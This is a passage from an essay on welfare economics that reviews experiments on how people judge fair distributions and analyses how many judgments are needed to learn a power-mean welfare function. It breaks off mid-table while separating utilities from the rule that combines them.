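Participants in these scenarios could choose only among fixed proposals, but in the experiments described in *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992), people chose the principle itself. Frohlich and Oppenheimer wanted to test a disagreement between John Harsanyi and John Rawls over what people would choose if they did not know their own share of income. Harsanyi thought they would maximise the group's utility, and Rawls thought they would make the worst-off person as well off as possible. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argued that neither could settle this by reasoning alone, because agreement in a group involves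 give and take that one person can't simulate. They therefore had groups in the laboratory discuss principles of distribution and try to reach a unanimous decision, without members knowing their own future position.

Most groups chose to maximise average income subject to a floor, a minimum that everybody must receive, so they agreed with neither philosopher. Unlike maximin, this rule gives the worst-off person no special priority once they reach the floor. Above the floor, a dollar counts the same whoever receives it, so the rule is less egalitarian there than utilitarianism if extra money matters less to richer people.

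No single power mean represents such a rule. Suppose the floor is 3. Someone who follows the rule chooses (4, 4) over (9, 1), which implies a p below 0.5. Tripling these utilities gives (12, 12) and (27, 3). Nobody is below the floor in either, so the same person chooses (27, 3) for its higher average, which implies a p above 0.5. A power mean can't produce both choices, because multiplying all utilities by the same positive number never changes its ranking. The floor also creates a sudden jump, since (9, 3) is acceptable and (9, 2.99) is not. A researcher who fits a power mean to this person's answers would find no aversion to inequality when nobody is below the floor and strong aversion when someone is.

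A group's choice of a floor may also reflect bargaining more than its members' individual preferences. If some members want a high average and others want to protect the poor, a guaranteed minimum is a natural compromise, even if no member would have proposed it alone.

### Small gains for many against a large loss for one

Rules that look reasonable for three people can have consequences in larger populations that few would accept. Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2015), in *The tyranny puzzle in social preferences*, describe two such consequences as forms of tyranny. If the worst-off have absolute priority, a tiny gain for them justifies large losses for everyone else. If their priority is less than absolute, small benefits to enough well-off people can justify sacrificing the worst-off. In a questionnaire study, a majority of participants rejected both tyrannies.

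It is hard to reject both consistently. The proof by Cowell and colleagues combines the two rejections with the transfer principle and the requirements that an outcome is better if everyone gains and that copying a whole population leaves the ranking unchanged. To illustrate the proof, imagine 200,000 identical groups, each with one person on £10,000 and several on £50,000.

1. Someone who rejects the first tyranny might accept a change in which each poor person loses £1 and each richer person gains £100. Incomes are now £9,999 and £50,100.
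2. Someone who rejects the second might accept that one poor person gains £1,000 while every richer person loses £1, however many of them there are.
3. By the transfer principle, sharing that £1,000 among all 200,000 poor people makes things no worse. Each of them gets half a penny.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have happened 101 times. The richer people now have £49,999 and the poor have about £9,999.50.

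Everybody ends up with less than they had at the start, even though no step made things worse. The contradiction appears only if the population is large enough, which may be why people don't notice it.

According to Cowell and colleagues, preferences that avoid both tyrannies must take one of two odd forms. Either priority for the poor changes sharply at some threshold, much as it does with a floor, or aversion to inequality grows with the population. A respondent could also avoid both tyrannies by giving up the transfer principle, which Schokkaert and Tarroux report that a large share of people reject.

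Power means with a p of at most 1 satisfy the other conditions in the proof, so each must allow one of the tyrannies. Suppose a policy halves one person's income of £10,000 and gives £1 each to people who have £50,000. If we add up incomes, the policy is an improvement once more than 5,000 people gain. With the product it takes about 35,000, and with an alpha of 2 about 250,000. With the minimum no number is enough, but no benefit to the others could justify taking even £1 from the poorest person either.

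## Do people's judgments depend on more than how well off each person is?

The rules compared so far, including an average with a floor, depend only on how well off each person is. If two situations offer the same possible utilities, such a rule must select the same utilities in both. Experimenters can test whether people follow such a rule by keeping the utilities fixed and changing what they represent. When they do, people's choices usually change.

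### The same numbers as needs, tastes and beliefs

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked applicants to the Hebrew University how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith. Each applicant answered one question at the end of the entrance exam. In the needs version, the men want the fruit only for its vitamin F. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 from either. If Jones has 8 grapefruit and Smith has everything else, each gets 800 milligrams. The total is highest when Jones has all the grapefruit and Smith has all the avocados, which gives Jones 1,200 milligrams and Smith 600.

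The taste version uses the same numbers, in cents, for what the men would pay. Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, and Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In the beliefs version, 100 and 50 are the men's beliefs about the vitamin content, and nobody knows the actual amounts.

A fourth version is again about needs, but with two vitamins. Jones needs vitamin F, which only grapefruit contain, and his body uses half a milligram of vitamin G for each milligram of F. Smith needs only vitamin G, which only avocados contain. The men can reach the same utilities as before, but through different divisions of the fruit.

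| Utilities (Jones, Smith) | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) | Two vitamins (110) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (600, 600) | 8% | 9% | 34% | 2% |
| (600, 900) | 0% | 4% | 4% | 23% |
| (800, 800) | 82% | 28% | 51% | 37% |
| (900, 750) | 8% | 24% | 4% | not offered |
| (1,200, 600) | 2% | 35% | 7% | 38% |

These differences affect estimates of alpha. With equal person weights, someone who prefers (800, 800) to (900, 750) has an alpha above about 7.8, and someone who prefers (1,200, 600) to (900, 750) has one below about 1.6. A researcher who used only the needs version would conclude that 82% of applicants are close to maximin, while one who used only the taste version would find more people with an alpha below 1.6 than above 7.8.

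The gap widens when Smith's benefit from the fruit falls from 50 to 20. In the needs version, 82% of applicants still equalise, at 400 each. In the taste version, only 6% do, and 47% give Jones all the grapefruit. Applicants are far more willing to compensate Smith for a poor metabolism than for a weak taste for the fruit.

Applicants also compensate for needs only up to a point. When Smith gets just 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, equal intake means only about 200 milligrams each, and just 38% chose it. Another 27% preferred to give each man six grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which gives Jones 600 milligrams and Smith 164. An alpha above 4.4 implies preferring equal intake to that division, so if 82% of applicants had an alpha above 7.8, at least that many should have chosen equal intake.

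A defender of welfarism can object that the numbers aren't utilities in every version. What a man would pay for fruit does not obviously measure his well-being, and 800 milligrams of one vitamin may not benefit Jones as much as 800 of another benefits Smith. The answer sheets also listed each man's vitamin intake, which made equal totals easy to spot. Weinzierl (2017) avoided part of this problem by telling American respondents both the income and the well-being of each person. Weinzierl attributes one person's lower well-being to envy, and according to Schokkaert and Tarroux, about half of the respondents did not think this justified compensating that person.

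### Income from effort and income from luck

Schokkaert and Tarroux report that since Fong's work in 2001, researchers have generally accepted that people distinguish between income differences that come from effort and those that come from luck. In one study they describe, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) recruited workers online and paired them. One worker in each pair started with $6 and the other with nothing. The $6 went to a randomly chosen worker in the luck treatment and to the more productive worker in the merit treatment. Spectators in Norway and the United States then chose one of seven ways to split the $6, from (6, 0) to (0, 6), and redistribution cost nothing.

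In the luck treatment, about 80% of Norwegians and 55% of Americans split the money equally. In the merit treatment, only 35% of Norwegians did, and more than 40% chose (4, 2), while Americans most often chose (4, 2) or (6, 0). The possible payments were the same in both treatments, so any rule based only on the final payments would select the same split in both.

Judgments also depend on people's earlier choices. In an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues (2013), spectators shared money between a lucky and an unlucky risk-taker, but they did not take money from someone who had played safe and give it to an unlucky risk-taker.

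Beliefs about how people got their incomes affect the estimates of alpha for income. Two people can hold the same view of fairness and still answer a question about taxes differently, because one thinks the rich worked for their money and the other thinks they were lucky. If the question doesn't mention where the incomes came from, the estimated alpha reflects both respondents' values and their beliefs about the economy.

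### Transfers that leave the poorest behind

Many people's judgments conflict with the transfer principle. Amiel and Cowell (1999) showed 620 students in five cities two lists of incomes, (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and (1, 5, 6, 10, 13), and asked which would make the community better off. The second list differs only by a transfer of one unit from the third person to the second, so it is better according to the principle. Only 47% of the students agreed with the principle in numerical form, and 33% agreed when they read a description of it.

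Schokkaert and Tarroux explain that the transfer leaves the poorest person further behind the next poorest, by 4 units instead of 3. But almost everyone approves of transfers from the richest person to the poorest. No power mean fits both reactions, because for any given p, either all such transfers raise the power mean or none do.

Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) tested the principle on a representative sample of 1,028 French adults. Participants compared pairs of income lists for five people and said which was less unequal. In each pair, one list came from the other by moving a single unit from a richer to a poorer person. Participants agreed with the principle in 38% of cases, disagreed in 20%, and saw no difference in 42%. Among the 448 participants who always recognised a perfectly equal list as the less unequal one, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%.

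In that smaller group, 67% of answers approved a transfer from the richest to the poorest, but only 39% approved transfers that involved neither of them. The abstract's figure of up to 60% of respondents rejecting standard transfers must therefore include neutral answers, which violate only a strict version of the principle.

Consistent support is rarer than these averages suggest. Aymeric and Magdalou reexamined five earlier studies of students and found that only 10% to 26% answered every question as the principle requires.

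This is weaker evidence against welfarism than the fruit experiments, because the lists contain incomes. If people feel worse when they fall further behind their neighbours, the transfer reduces the poorest person's utility, so it doesn't simply move utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one. The French participants also judged inequality, which is only one part of how good an outcome is. But the results still count against fitting a power mean directly to incomes, which is what most of the income studies do.

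### Functions outside the power-mean family

Each axiom behind the power means is a place where another function could depart from them. The Kolm-Pollak function, named after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, gives up the axiom about multiplying utilities:

W(u) = −(1/κ) × log[(e^(−κu₁) + … + e^(−κuₙ))/n]

The parameter κ is positive, and a higher κ gives more weight to the worst-off. Adding the same number to every utility leaves the ranking unchanged, but multiplying every utility by the same number can reverse it. The vectors (9, 1) and (4, 4) tie when κ is about 0.13, and so do (19, 11) and (14, 14), but if we double the original utilities, a judge with that κ prefers (8, 8) to (18, 2). So the function doesn't need a meaningful zero, but κ depends on the unit of utility. The function would suit people who, in a test like the one suggested for Moore and colleagues,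 keep choosing the equal option after 50 is added to every benefit.

Rank-dependent functions drop the axiom that people who are equally well off under both outcomes don't affect which outcome is better. They rank people from poorest to richest and give each position a fixed weight. In the version behind the Gini index, the most common measure of income inequality, the weights for three people are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1. Suppose A and B can have 4 each, or 10 and 1. If a third person, C, has 0 either way, the equal option scores higher, 16 to 13. If C has 20 either way, the unequal option scores higher, 55 to 52. A rank-dependent function can also fit the common reaction to transfers if the third-poorest position has a higher weight than the second-poorest and the poorest has the highest weight.

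Aymeric and Magdalou fitted a one-parameter rank-dependent function and a power function to each of the 448 participants' answers. The rank-dependent function fitted better for about 70% of participants. Its median parameter was between 2.0 and 2.2, depending on the fitting algorithm, and a value of 2 corresponds to the Gini index. For the power function, the two algorithms gave median alphas of 0.31 and 0.74 from the same answers.

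The match with the Gini index holds only for the median. When Aymeric and Magdalou estimated each weight separately, only 10% to 36% of participants had weights that satisfy the transfer principle, as the Gini index's weights always do. Every pair of lists had the same total, so the answers can't show how much total income people would give up for equality.

Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, let the degree of inequality aversion depend on how well the society is doing. They start from medical triage. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest, but in a crisis they turn to the patients most likely to survive. In the simplest version of the model, welfare v is a mixture of the average and the minimum:

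v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum

Welfare appears on both sides of the equation because the level of welfare determines the rule used to calculate it. When the utilities are chances of survival, the solution is v = average/(1 + average − minimum). Suppose one policy gives two patients chances of 90% and 10%, and another gives each 40%. The first scores 0.36 and the second 0.40. If we divide all the chances by ten, the first scores 0.048 and the second 0.040, so the ranking reverses. A power mean would rank the policies the same way in both cases.

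Echenique and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which priority for the worst-off grows as welfare falls. One example ranks outcomes by the minimum welfare until the worst-off person reaches a threshold, and by the average after that. This is close to the rule that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose, which was to maximize the average with a floor. But Echenique and colleagues base their argument for the triage version on axioms and medical guidelines, so it is still unclear whether ordinary people would switch in this way. An experiment could test this by offering the same choice at two scales.

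I think the rank-dependent functions are the best supported of the three alternatives. But all three take only a utility vector as input, so none can treat needs differently from tastes, or effort differently from luck, when the utilities are the same.

### Putting history into the utilities or the weights

A welfarist can reply that the utilities in these experiments were incomplete. Perhaps the more productive worker tried harder, and (4, 2) leaves both workers equally well off once we subtract the burden of that effort. Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet's theory of fair allocation goes further and builds ideas about responsibility and compensation into the definition of well-being. Schokkaert and Tarroux see promise in this, but ask whether it moves too far from the intuition that well-being has some psychological basis.

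Counting what people deserve as part of how well off they are also makes the inference circular, because we then can't use the utilities to find out what judges think people deserve. Judges disagree about this, too. Schokkaert and Overlaet (1989), in *Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice*, found that respondents regarded effort as the main justification for income differences but disagreed strongly about rewards for innate ability.

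The other option is to keep the utilities unchanged and give the more productive worker a larger person weight. This can reproduce the choices, but it makes alpha hard to estimate. When redistribution is free and any split is possible, the best split satisfies (x₁/x₂)^alpha = w₁/w₂, where x is a worker's payment and w is their weight. A spectator who chooses (4, 2) may have an alpha of 1 and weights of 2 to 1, or an alpha of 2 and weights of 4 to 1. Almås and colleagues also ran a treatment in which redistribution was costly, and varying the cost in this way can help separate alpha from the weights.

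The weights would also have to change with the history of each case, so what we learn about one dispute may not apply to the next. Labelling each case as one of needs or of tastes doesn't fully solve this. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials, which could be a need, a taste or something else. Their beliefs version is just as hard to label. If both men value a milligram of vitamin at one cent, Jones will pay $1.00 for a grapefruit and Smith 50 cents for either fruit, which is almost exactly the taste version. Yet 51% of applicants equalised the utilities in the beliefs version and only 28% in the taste version. Even the label "needs" covers both the original question and the one with two vitamins, which applicants also answered differently.

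A more modest approach is to record where each person's utility came from and estimate separate weights for a few broad sources, such as luck and effort. Researchers can then check whether those weights predict judgments that weren't used to estimate them. If they record only the utilities, the estimated alpha will depend on how many of the cases involved luck.

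## How many judgments are needed to learn the function?

The number of judgments needed ranges from eight to several million, depending on how reliable the judge is and whether the researcher chooses the comparisons. If the judge never makes a mistake and the researcher chooses each comparison based on the last answer, eight comparisons can narrow p to a range of about 0.02. If the comparisons come from past decisions and the judge may be inconsistent, the available guarantee for a group of 18 people requires about four million comparisons.

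Pardeshi and colleagues prove guarantees of the second kind for power means. They assume that each option gives each of d people a positive utility, which the researcher knows. The judge can be one official or a group that reaches a consensus. *Learning Decision-Making Functions Given Cardinal and Ordinal Consensus Data*, a one-page precursor by Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues, describes the judge as such a group. The researcher receives cases drawn independently from one source, such as an agency's past decisions. For each case, the judge either puts a number on the welfare of one utility vector or says which of two vectors is better.

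The researcher then looks for the power mean that fits the sample best, a method called empirical risk minimisation. With comparisons, this means finding the p, and if necessary the person weights, that mispredict the fewest verdicts. A function that fits the sample may still do badly on new cases, especially if it comes from a very flexible family, which can match almost any set of answers by luck. Learning theorists therefore use a measure of the family's flexibility to derive the sample complexity, the number of judgments that guarantees, with high probability, a function close to the best in the family.

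### Learning from welfare values

When the judge gives numbers, the pseudo-dimension measures how flexible the family of welfare functions is. Given several utility vectors and a threshold for each, every function in the family gives a yes or no for each vector, depending on whether the vector's welfare is above its threshold. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of vectors for which, with suitable thresholds, the family can produce every combination of yes and no.

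For power means with known weights, the pseudo-dimension is 1, however many people there are. A power mean never falls as p rises, so the answer to whether it exceeds a given threshold changes at most once, from no to yes. For example, with equal weights, the welfare of (16, 1) is above 4 when p is above 0, and the welfare of (9, 1) is above 4 when p is above 0.5. The answer can therefore be yes for neither, for both or for (16, 1) alone, but never for (9, 1) alone.

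The number of judgments therefore doesn't grow with the size of the group, but it does grow with the range of the utilities, because Pardeshi and colleagues measure error as the squared difference between predicted and stated welfare. If the weights are unknown, however, the number grows like d log d. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so it gives the growth rate but not the number of judgments a particular study needs.

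Officials rarely put a number on the welfare of a policy, though. Their decisions usually show only which option they preferred.

### Learning from comparisons

For comparisons, the measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is the largest number m of pairs for which the family can produce all 2^m possible combinations of verdicts.

If we know the weights, only p can vary. With equal weights, as p increases from minus infinity to infinity, the verdict on (9, 1) and (4, 4) changes once, at p = 0.5. With more people, a verdict can change more often. For example, (1, 25, 36) and (4, 9, 49) both add up to 62, and their square roots both add up to 12, so they tie at p = 1 and at p = 0.5. Between those values (1, 25, 36) is better, and outside them (4, 9, 49) is better. A judge who prefers (1, 25, 36) must have a p between 0.5 and 1, but one who prefers (4, 9, 49) could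 have a p below 0.5 or above 1.

The number of changes has a limit. Two vectors u and v tie when

w₁u₁^p + … + w_d u_d^p − w₁v₁^p − … − w_d v_d^p = 0

Since u^p equals e^(p log u), the left-hand side is a sum of 2d exponentials in p, which can be zero at no more than 2d − 1 values of p. One pair therefore divides the line of possible p values at no more than 2d − 1 points, and m pairs divide it into at most (2d − 1)m + 1 pieces. The verdicts don't change within a piece, so the family can produce at most one combination of verdicts per piece.

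With 18 people, eight pairs give at most 281 pieces, enough for all 256 combinations. Nine pairs give at most 316 pieces, fewer than the 512 combinations, so the VC dimension is at most 8. In general, Pardeshi and colleagues show that the VC dimension is below 2(log₂ d + 1) for d people, so doubling the number of people adds only 2 to this limit.

If the weights are also unknown, we have to count the combinations of verdicts for every set of weights. At a fixed p, raising all the utilities to the power p turns each comparison into a comparison of weighted sums, which can produce at most (m + 1)^d combinations of verdicts on m pairs. As p changes, new combinations can appear only where d of the pairs become linearly dependent, and finding those values of p again means finding the roots of a sum of exponentials. Multiplying the two counts gives a VC dimension below 8(d log₂ d + 1), which is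 about 608 for 18 people.

Pardeshi and colleagues also prove lower bounds. With known weights, the VC dimension is at least log₂ d + 1, so growth with log d is unavoidable. They found this surprising, since one might expect a single unknown number to be equally easy to learn regardless of the group's size. With unknown weights, the VC dimension is at least d − 1, because at p = 1 the problem is ordinary linear classification. The upper and lower bounds for this case differ by a factor of log d.

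In both the published paper and the preprint, the lemma assigns these lower bounds to the wrong cases. As printed, the bound of d − 1 applies to known weights. The VC dimension for 18 people would then be at least 17, but the same lemma implies that it is below 10.4. The proof in the appendix assigns the bounds correctly.

### Where four million comes from

The guarantee concerns the learned function's excess error, meaning how much more often it gets a new comparison wrong than the best power mean does. With known weights and n comparisons, the excess error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

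16 × √[(2(log₂ d + 1) × ln(n + 1) + ln(8/δ)) / n]

For 18 people and a confidence of 95% (δ = 0.05), n has to be about 4.16 million to bring the expression down to 0.1. If the weights are unknown, the corresponding bound requires about 304 million. Adding people increases the required n much less than not knowing the weights does. With known weights, 100 million people require an n of about 24 million, less than six times the figure for 18 people.

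In practice, fewer comparisons are enough, because the guarantee covers any source of comparisons and any judge, even one who answers at random, and the constants in the proof are larger than necessary. Pardeshi and colleagues' bound for noisy answers has smaller constants. With the noise set to zero, it requires only about 465,000 comparisons for the same 18 people.

The number falls much further if the judge follows some power mean exactly and never errs. A single wrong prediction then rules out a candidate p, so we no longer have to estimate how often each candidate is wrong. A standard bound for this case, combined with the count of pieces above, gives about 400 randomly drawn comparisons. The earlier figure of four million is larger mostly because it allows for a judge who makes errors or doesn't follow any power mean.

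### Judges who make mistakes

Pardeshi and colleagues model mistakes in two ways. In the simpler model, each verdict has the same probability ρ of being reversed, whatever the question. Counting disagreements with the judge would therefore misstate a candidate function's error rate, so they correct the score. If a quarter of the verdicts are wrong, a function gets −0.5 for each verdict it matches and 1.5 for each one it misses. A function that always picks the truly better option matches three-quarters of the verdicts and averages 0, and one that always picks the worse option averages 1. These averages equal the error rates the functions would have without noise.

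Correcting for wrong verdicts requires a sample larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the fraction of verdicts that are wrong. If a quarter are wrong, we need about four times as many verdicts, and if 40% are wrong, about 25 times as many. The researcher would also have to estimate ρ to make the correction.

People probably make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal, and the other model, logistic noise, allows for this. If the judge's power mean is M(u) for one option and M(v) for the other, the probability of choosing u is

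M(u)^τ / (M(u)^τ + M(v)^τ)

A judge with equal weights and a p of 0 values (9, 1) at 3 and (4, 4) at 4. This judge chooses (9, 1) with a probability of 3/7, or 43%, if τ is 1, but only 5% if τ is 10. Pardeshi and colleagues call τ the temperature, but a higher τ means fewer mistakes. Their method estimates τ along with p.

With known weights, the number of judgments needed under logistic noise doesn't grow with the number of people. This is because the guarantee now concerns how well the function predicts the probability of each answer, rather than the share of wrong verdicts. That probability changes smoothly with p, so a verdict that flips near a tie has little effect.

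Both models assume that mistakes are random. If a judge consistently leans away from extreme outcomes, for example, more data will only give a more precise estimate of the leaning.

### Fitting a simulated judge

Even with enough data, the best-fitting function is hard to find. The verdict on a pair of vectors can flip back and forth as p changes, so a program that improves p in small steps may stop before it reaches the best value. Pardeshi and colleagues give an example of two vectors for six people that tie at five values of p. Changing one of the vectors slightly leaves only three ties. If a judge with a p above 6 compares both pairs, a gradual search can get stuck at a p between 3 and 4.

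Their program therefore tries 71 values of p, from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1. For each value, it starts from several different sets of weights and adjusts them gradually to reduce the error. It keeps the combination that fits best. This takes about 30 minutes on one graphics card. The grid covers alphas from −2.5 to 4.5, so it would miss the values of 10 or 29 that some health studies report.

To test the program, Pardeshi and colleagues used models of the preferences of 18 real stakeholders in a food-donation charity, which came from an earlier participatory project. The models give each stakeholder's utility for sending a donation to each of several hundred organisations. However, the researchers simulated the welfare judgments by choosing p, drawing the weights at random, and applying a formula with added noise, so the test doesn't show what the charity's staff or anyone else considers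 fair.

One simulated judge had a p of 2.72, which favours the better-off, and gave welfare values. With 50 to 800 judgments, the average estimate of p stayed between roughly 2.65 and 2.85. A second simulated judge had a p of −1.62 and made 500 to 8,000 comparisons. Predictions improved as the sample grew and the noise fell, but the estimates of p were much less stable, ranging from roughly −2.5 to −0.5. The estimates were more consistent in a repeat with a p of 1.62.

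Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that this is because the loss, the measure of how badly a function fits, changes less with p when p is negative. The value a function gives to a utility vector can behave the same way. With equal weights, (9, 1, 1) is worth 4.7 at p = 1.62 and 5.9 at p = 2.62, an increase of 25%. Between p = −1.62 and p = −2.62, its value falls only from 1.27 to 1.17, or 8%. At negative powers, the two people with a utility of 1 largely determine the value, so lowering p further changes it little.

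But this depends on the vector. For (9, 9, 1), low values of p are easier to tell apart than high ones. In general, replacing every utility by its reciprocal turns a problem with power p into the same problem with power −p, so negative powers are not inherently harder to learn from comparisons. The difficulty must come from how the 18 stakeholders' utilities are spread, and a different set of options might have made −1.62 easy to find.

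Pardeshi and colleagues also ran simulations with invented utilities for 5 to 50 people and a p of 0.9. On average, only 71.4% of the comparisons the program learned from had the correct verdict. Given the weights, the program still correctly predicted more than 93% of noise-free verdicts on average, from at most about 10,000 comparisons. When it also had to learn the weights, accuracy fell as the group grew.

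### Good predictions from the wrong p

A function can predict verdicts well and still have the wrong p, because an error in p changes the prediction only for pairs of options that tie at some value between the true p and the estimate. In the Focused scenarios of Moore and colleagues, the sum and the product favour different options in only 0.8% of cases. If a judge always maximised the product in these scenarios, a researcher who concluded that the judge maximised the sum (p = 1) would still predict more than 99% of the choices.

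So the guarantees for comparisons apply to predictions and not to p. They are enough for imitating a decision maker in similar cases, but not for understanding their idea of fairness. That requires a sample with pairs of options that would be tied at a value of p close to the true one. Past decisions may contain few such pairs, especially if officials mostly faced choices where one option was better for everyone. Unknown weights also make p harder to learn, since their effect can look like that of p.

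### Choosing the questions

A researcher who can choose the comparisons can use them to test the values of p that are still possible. Suppose a judge weights people equally, has a p of 0.3 and never errs, and the researcher knows only that p is between −3 and 1. Each question asks the judge to choose between (9, 1) and an equal outcome. The researcher sets each person's share in the equal outcome to the power mean of (9, 1), calculated with p at the midpoint of the remaining range, so the judge prefers (9, 1) exactly when the judge's p is above the midpoint.

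| Question | Midpoint | Utility of each person in the equal outcome | Judge prefers | Remaining range of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1.80 | (9, 1) | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.00 | (9, 1) | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.00 | equal | 0 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.48 | (9, 1) | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 3.74 | equal | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.313 | 3.61 | equal | 0.25 to 0.313 |
| 7 | 0.281 | 3.55 | (9, 1) | 0.281 to 0.313 |
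| 8 | 0.297 | 3.58 | (9, 1) | 0.297 to 0.313 |

Each answer halves the range, so eight answers reduce it from 4 to 4/256, or about 0.016. The researcher would need a fixed list of 255 questions to get the same precision.

Machine-learning researchers use the same idea under the name metric elicitation. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) considers a doctor who has a view of how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. People are often inaccurate when they state such a trade-off as a number, so the doctor only says which of two diagnostic programs is better. The algorithm treats the trade-off as an angle between 0 and 90 degrees and halves the range with every four comparisons. It needs 28 comparisons to reach a tolerance of 0.02 radians, or about one degree. The paper proves that the number of comparisons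 grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision, and that no method can improve on this rate.

Halving is riskier with real judges. In question 8 of the table, the judge must choose between (9, 1), which is as good as 3.584 for everyone, and 3.58 for everyone. With logistic noise and a τ of 10, the answer is almost random. The judge already has a 25% chance of answering question 3 wrongly, and after that mistake the search never returns to values below 0.5.

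The harm depends on the kind of mistake. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that the doctor errs only when two options are closer than some fixed margin. The search can then take a wrong turn only when the midpoint is already near the truth, so it still ends close to it. For our judge, a margin of 5% in welfare would leave p uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction, no matter how many questions followed. If the judge can also err on easy questions, the researcher has to repeat questions or track probabilities instead of discarding half the range each time.

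*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) describes an experiment in which people judged the fairness of algorithms, to find out which formal notion of fairness matched their views. The tests took time and quickly became repetitive, so a program chose each participant's next test based on their earlier answers. It kept a probability for every notion and updated these probabilities after each answer. If the underlying model allows for mistakes, one answer that conflicts with a notion lowers its probability without ruling it out.

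Well-chosen questions can also separate the weights from p. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, 2020) gives a method for learning how bad errors are, how bad gaps between groups are, and how to trade one off against the other. The first questions compare options in which, within each option, every group has the same error rates, so the answers depend only on how bad the errors are. Later questions bring in the gaps and then the trade-off. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) includes a shorter procedure for learning the trade-off when the other two are already known.

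Something similar should work for power means, because p hardly matters when everyone is almost equally well off. Whether a judge prefers (11, 10) or (10, 10.5) depends mainly on A's weight. The two outcomes tie when A's weight is 0.33 if p is 1, and 0.35 if p is −3. A researcher could estimate the weights from such pairs first and then use more unequal outcomes to find p. But this requires the judge to notice small differences.

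Choosing questions adaptively also gives judges a new way to influence the result. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) deals with experiments that estimate a person's aversion to risk, another single number that describes a curve. Someone who understands the algorithm may give misleading answers early to get more favourable questions later. Officials who know that a program will imitate them might have similar reasons to misreport.

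### If no power mean is right

The guarantees only limit how much worse the learned function does than the best power mean. If the best power mean gets 30% of the judge's verdicts wrong, a learned function that gets 40% wrong still meets a guarantee of 0.1. More data can bring its error down to 30% but no lower.

The judge described earlier maximises the average subject to a floor of 3, and so prefers (4, 4) to (9, 1) but (27, 3) to (12, 12). An equally weighted power mean with any p other than 0.5 gets one of these verdicts wrong. If the sample contains the two comparisons in equal numbers, no power mean does better than chance. Otherwise, the best-fitting p is below 0.5 if the first comparison is more common and above 0.5 if the second is. The estimate then depends on which cases happened to be in the sample, and a larger sample makes it look more certain without making it more meaningful.

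Restricting the search to power means rules out some strange functions, and Pardeshi and colleagues argue that it reduces the danger of a badly specified model because the family rests on reasonable axioms. But many people's judgments violate those axioms, so the restriction makes a bad fit more likely when the goal is to describe what people think. One way to check for a bad fit is to ask the judge some questions twice. If the judge repeats 90% of the verdicts and the best power mean predicts only 70%, noise can't explain the gap.

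The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same source. If a function is learned from decisions about schools and restaurants, the guarantee doesn't extend to decisions about vaccines. This weakens the case for using a learned function to imitate a successful decision maker in other domains.

Most related work since 2024 addresses neighbouring problems. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, take the welfare function as given and learn people's utilities while distributing resources to them. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) contains a method for estimating average utility from a single question to each voter, and a version for an inequality-averse objective, but the degree of aversion is an input. Cousins had also studied how to maximise a known power mean, and found that the data required can grow exponentially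 as p or the smallest person weight approaches 0. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) poses the inverse question of which welfare function a given policy is optimising, but mainly as a direction for research. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) comes closer to covering a wider family of functions. Its method learns how evaluators combine scores on separate criteria into an overall score, with a penalty for complicated functions.

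The counting argument for comparisons extends to other welfare functions. Two utility vectors tie under the Kolm-Pollak function when a sum of 2d exponentials in κ is zero, so with known weights its VC dimension is also below 2(log₂ d + 1). A rank-dependent function is a weighted sum of the sorted utilities, so its VC dimension is at most d, or 18 for 18 people. Neither family needs many more comparisons than power means with known weights, at least for small groups. Researchers could therefore fit all three to the same comparisons and see which best predicts held-out verdicts.

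## Can people's utilities be separated from the rule that combines them?

They can, but only with assumptions that can't be tested with the judgments alone. The guarantees for learning a welfare function apply when the researcher knows how much utility each option gives each person. In most studies the researcher has incomes, survey scores or model predictions, and has to convert them into utilities. A judgment about incomes reflects both how the judge thinks income affects well-being and how the judge thinks different people's well-being should be combined, and different combinations of these two views can lead to the same judgments.

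### Incomes

Suppose an income of x gives a person a utility of x^(1 − g). The number g describes how quickly extra money loses its value. At g = 0 utility is proportional to income, and at g = 0.5 it is the square root of income. The judge adds up u^(1 − alpha)/(1 − alpha) over all persons, so each person contributes

x^((1 − g)(1 − alpha))/(1 − alpha)

This ranks income distributions exactly as the isoelastic function does, but with (1 − g)(1 − alpha) as the exponent. Aversion to income inequality is one minus the exponent:

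aversion over income = 1 − (1 − g)(1 − alpha) = g + alpha(1 − g)

The formula holds for g below 1. An inequality aversion of 0.75 over income fits a utilitarian who thinks that g is 0.75, a judge whose g and alpha are both 0.5, and a judge who thinks that an extra dollar adds the same utility at any income (g is 0) but whose alpha is 0.75. All three rank every pair of income distributions the same way, so asking them to compare more income distributions won't tell them apart.

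They do disagree about people who benefit differently from the same income. Suppose they divide £100 a day between C and D, and D has a disability and gets half as much utility as C from any income.

| g | alpha | Aversion over income | C gets | D gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
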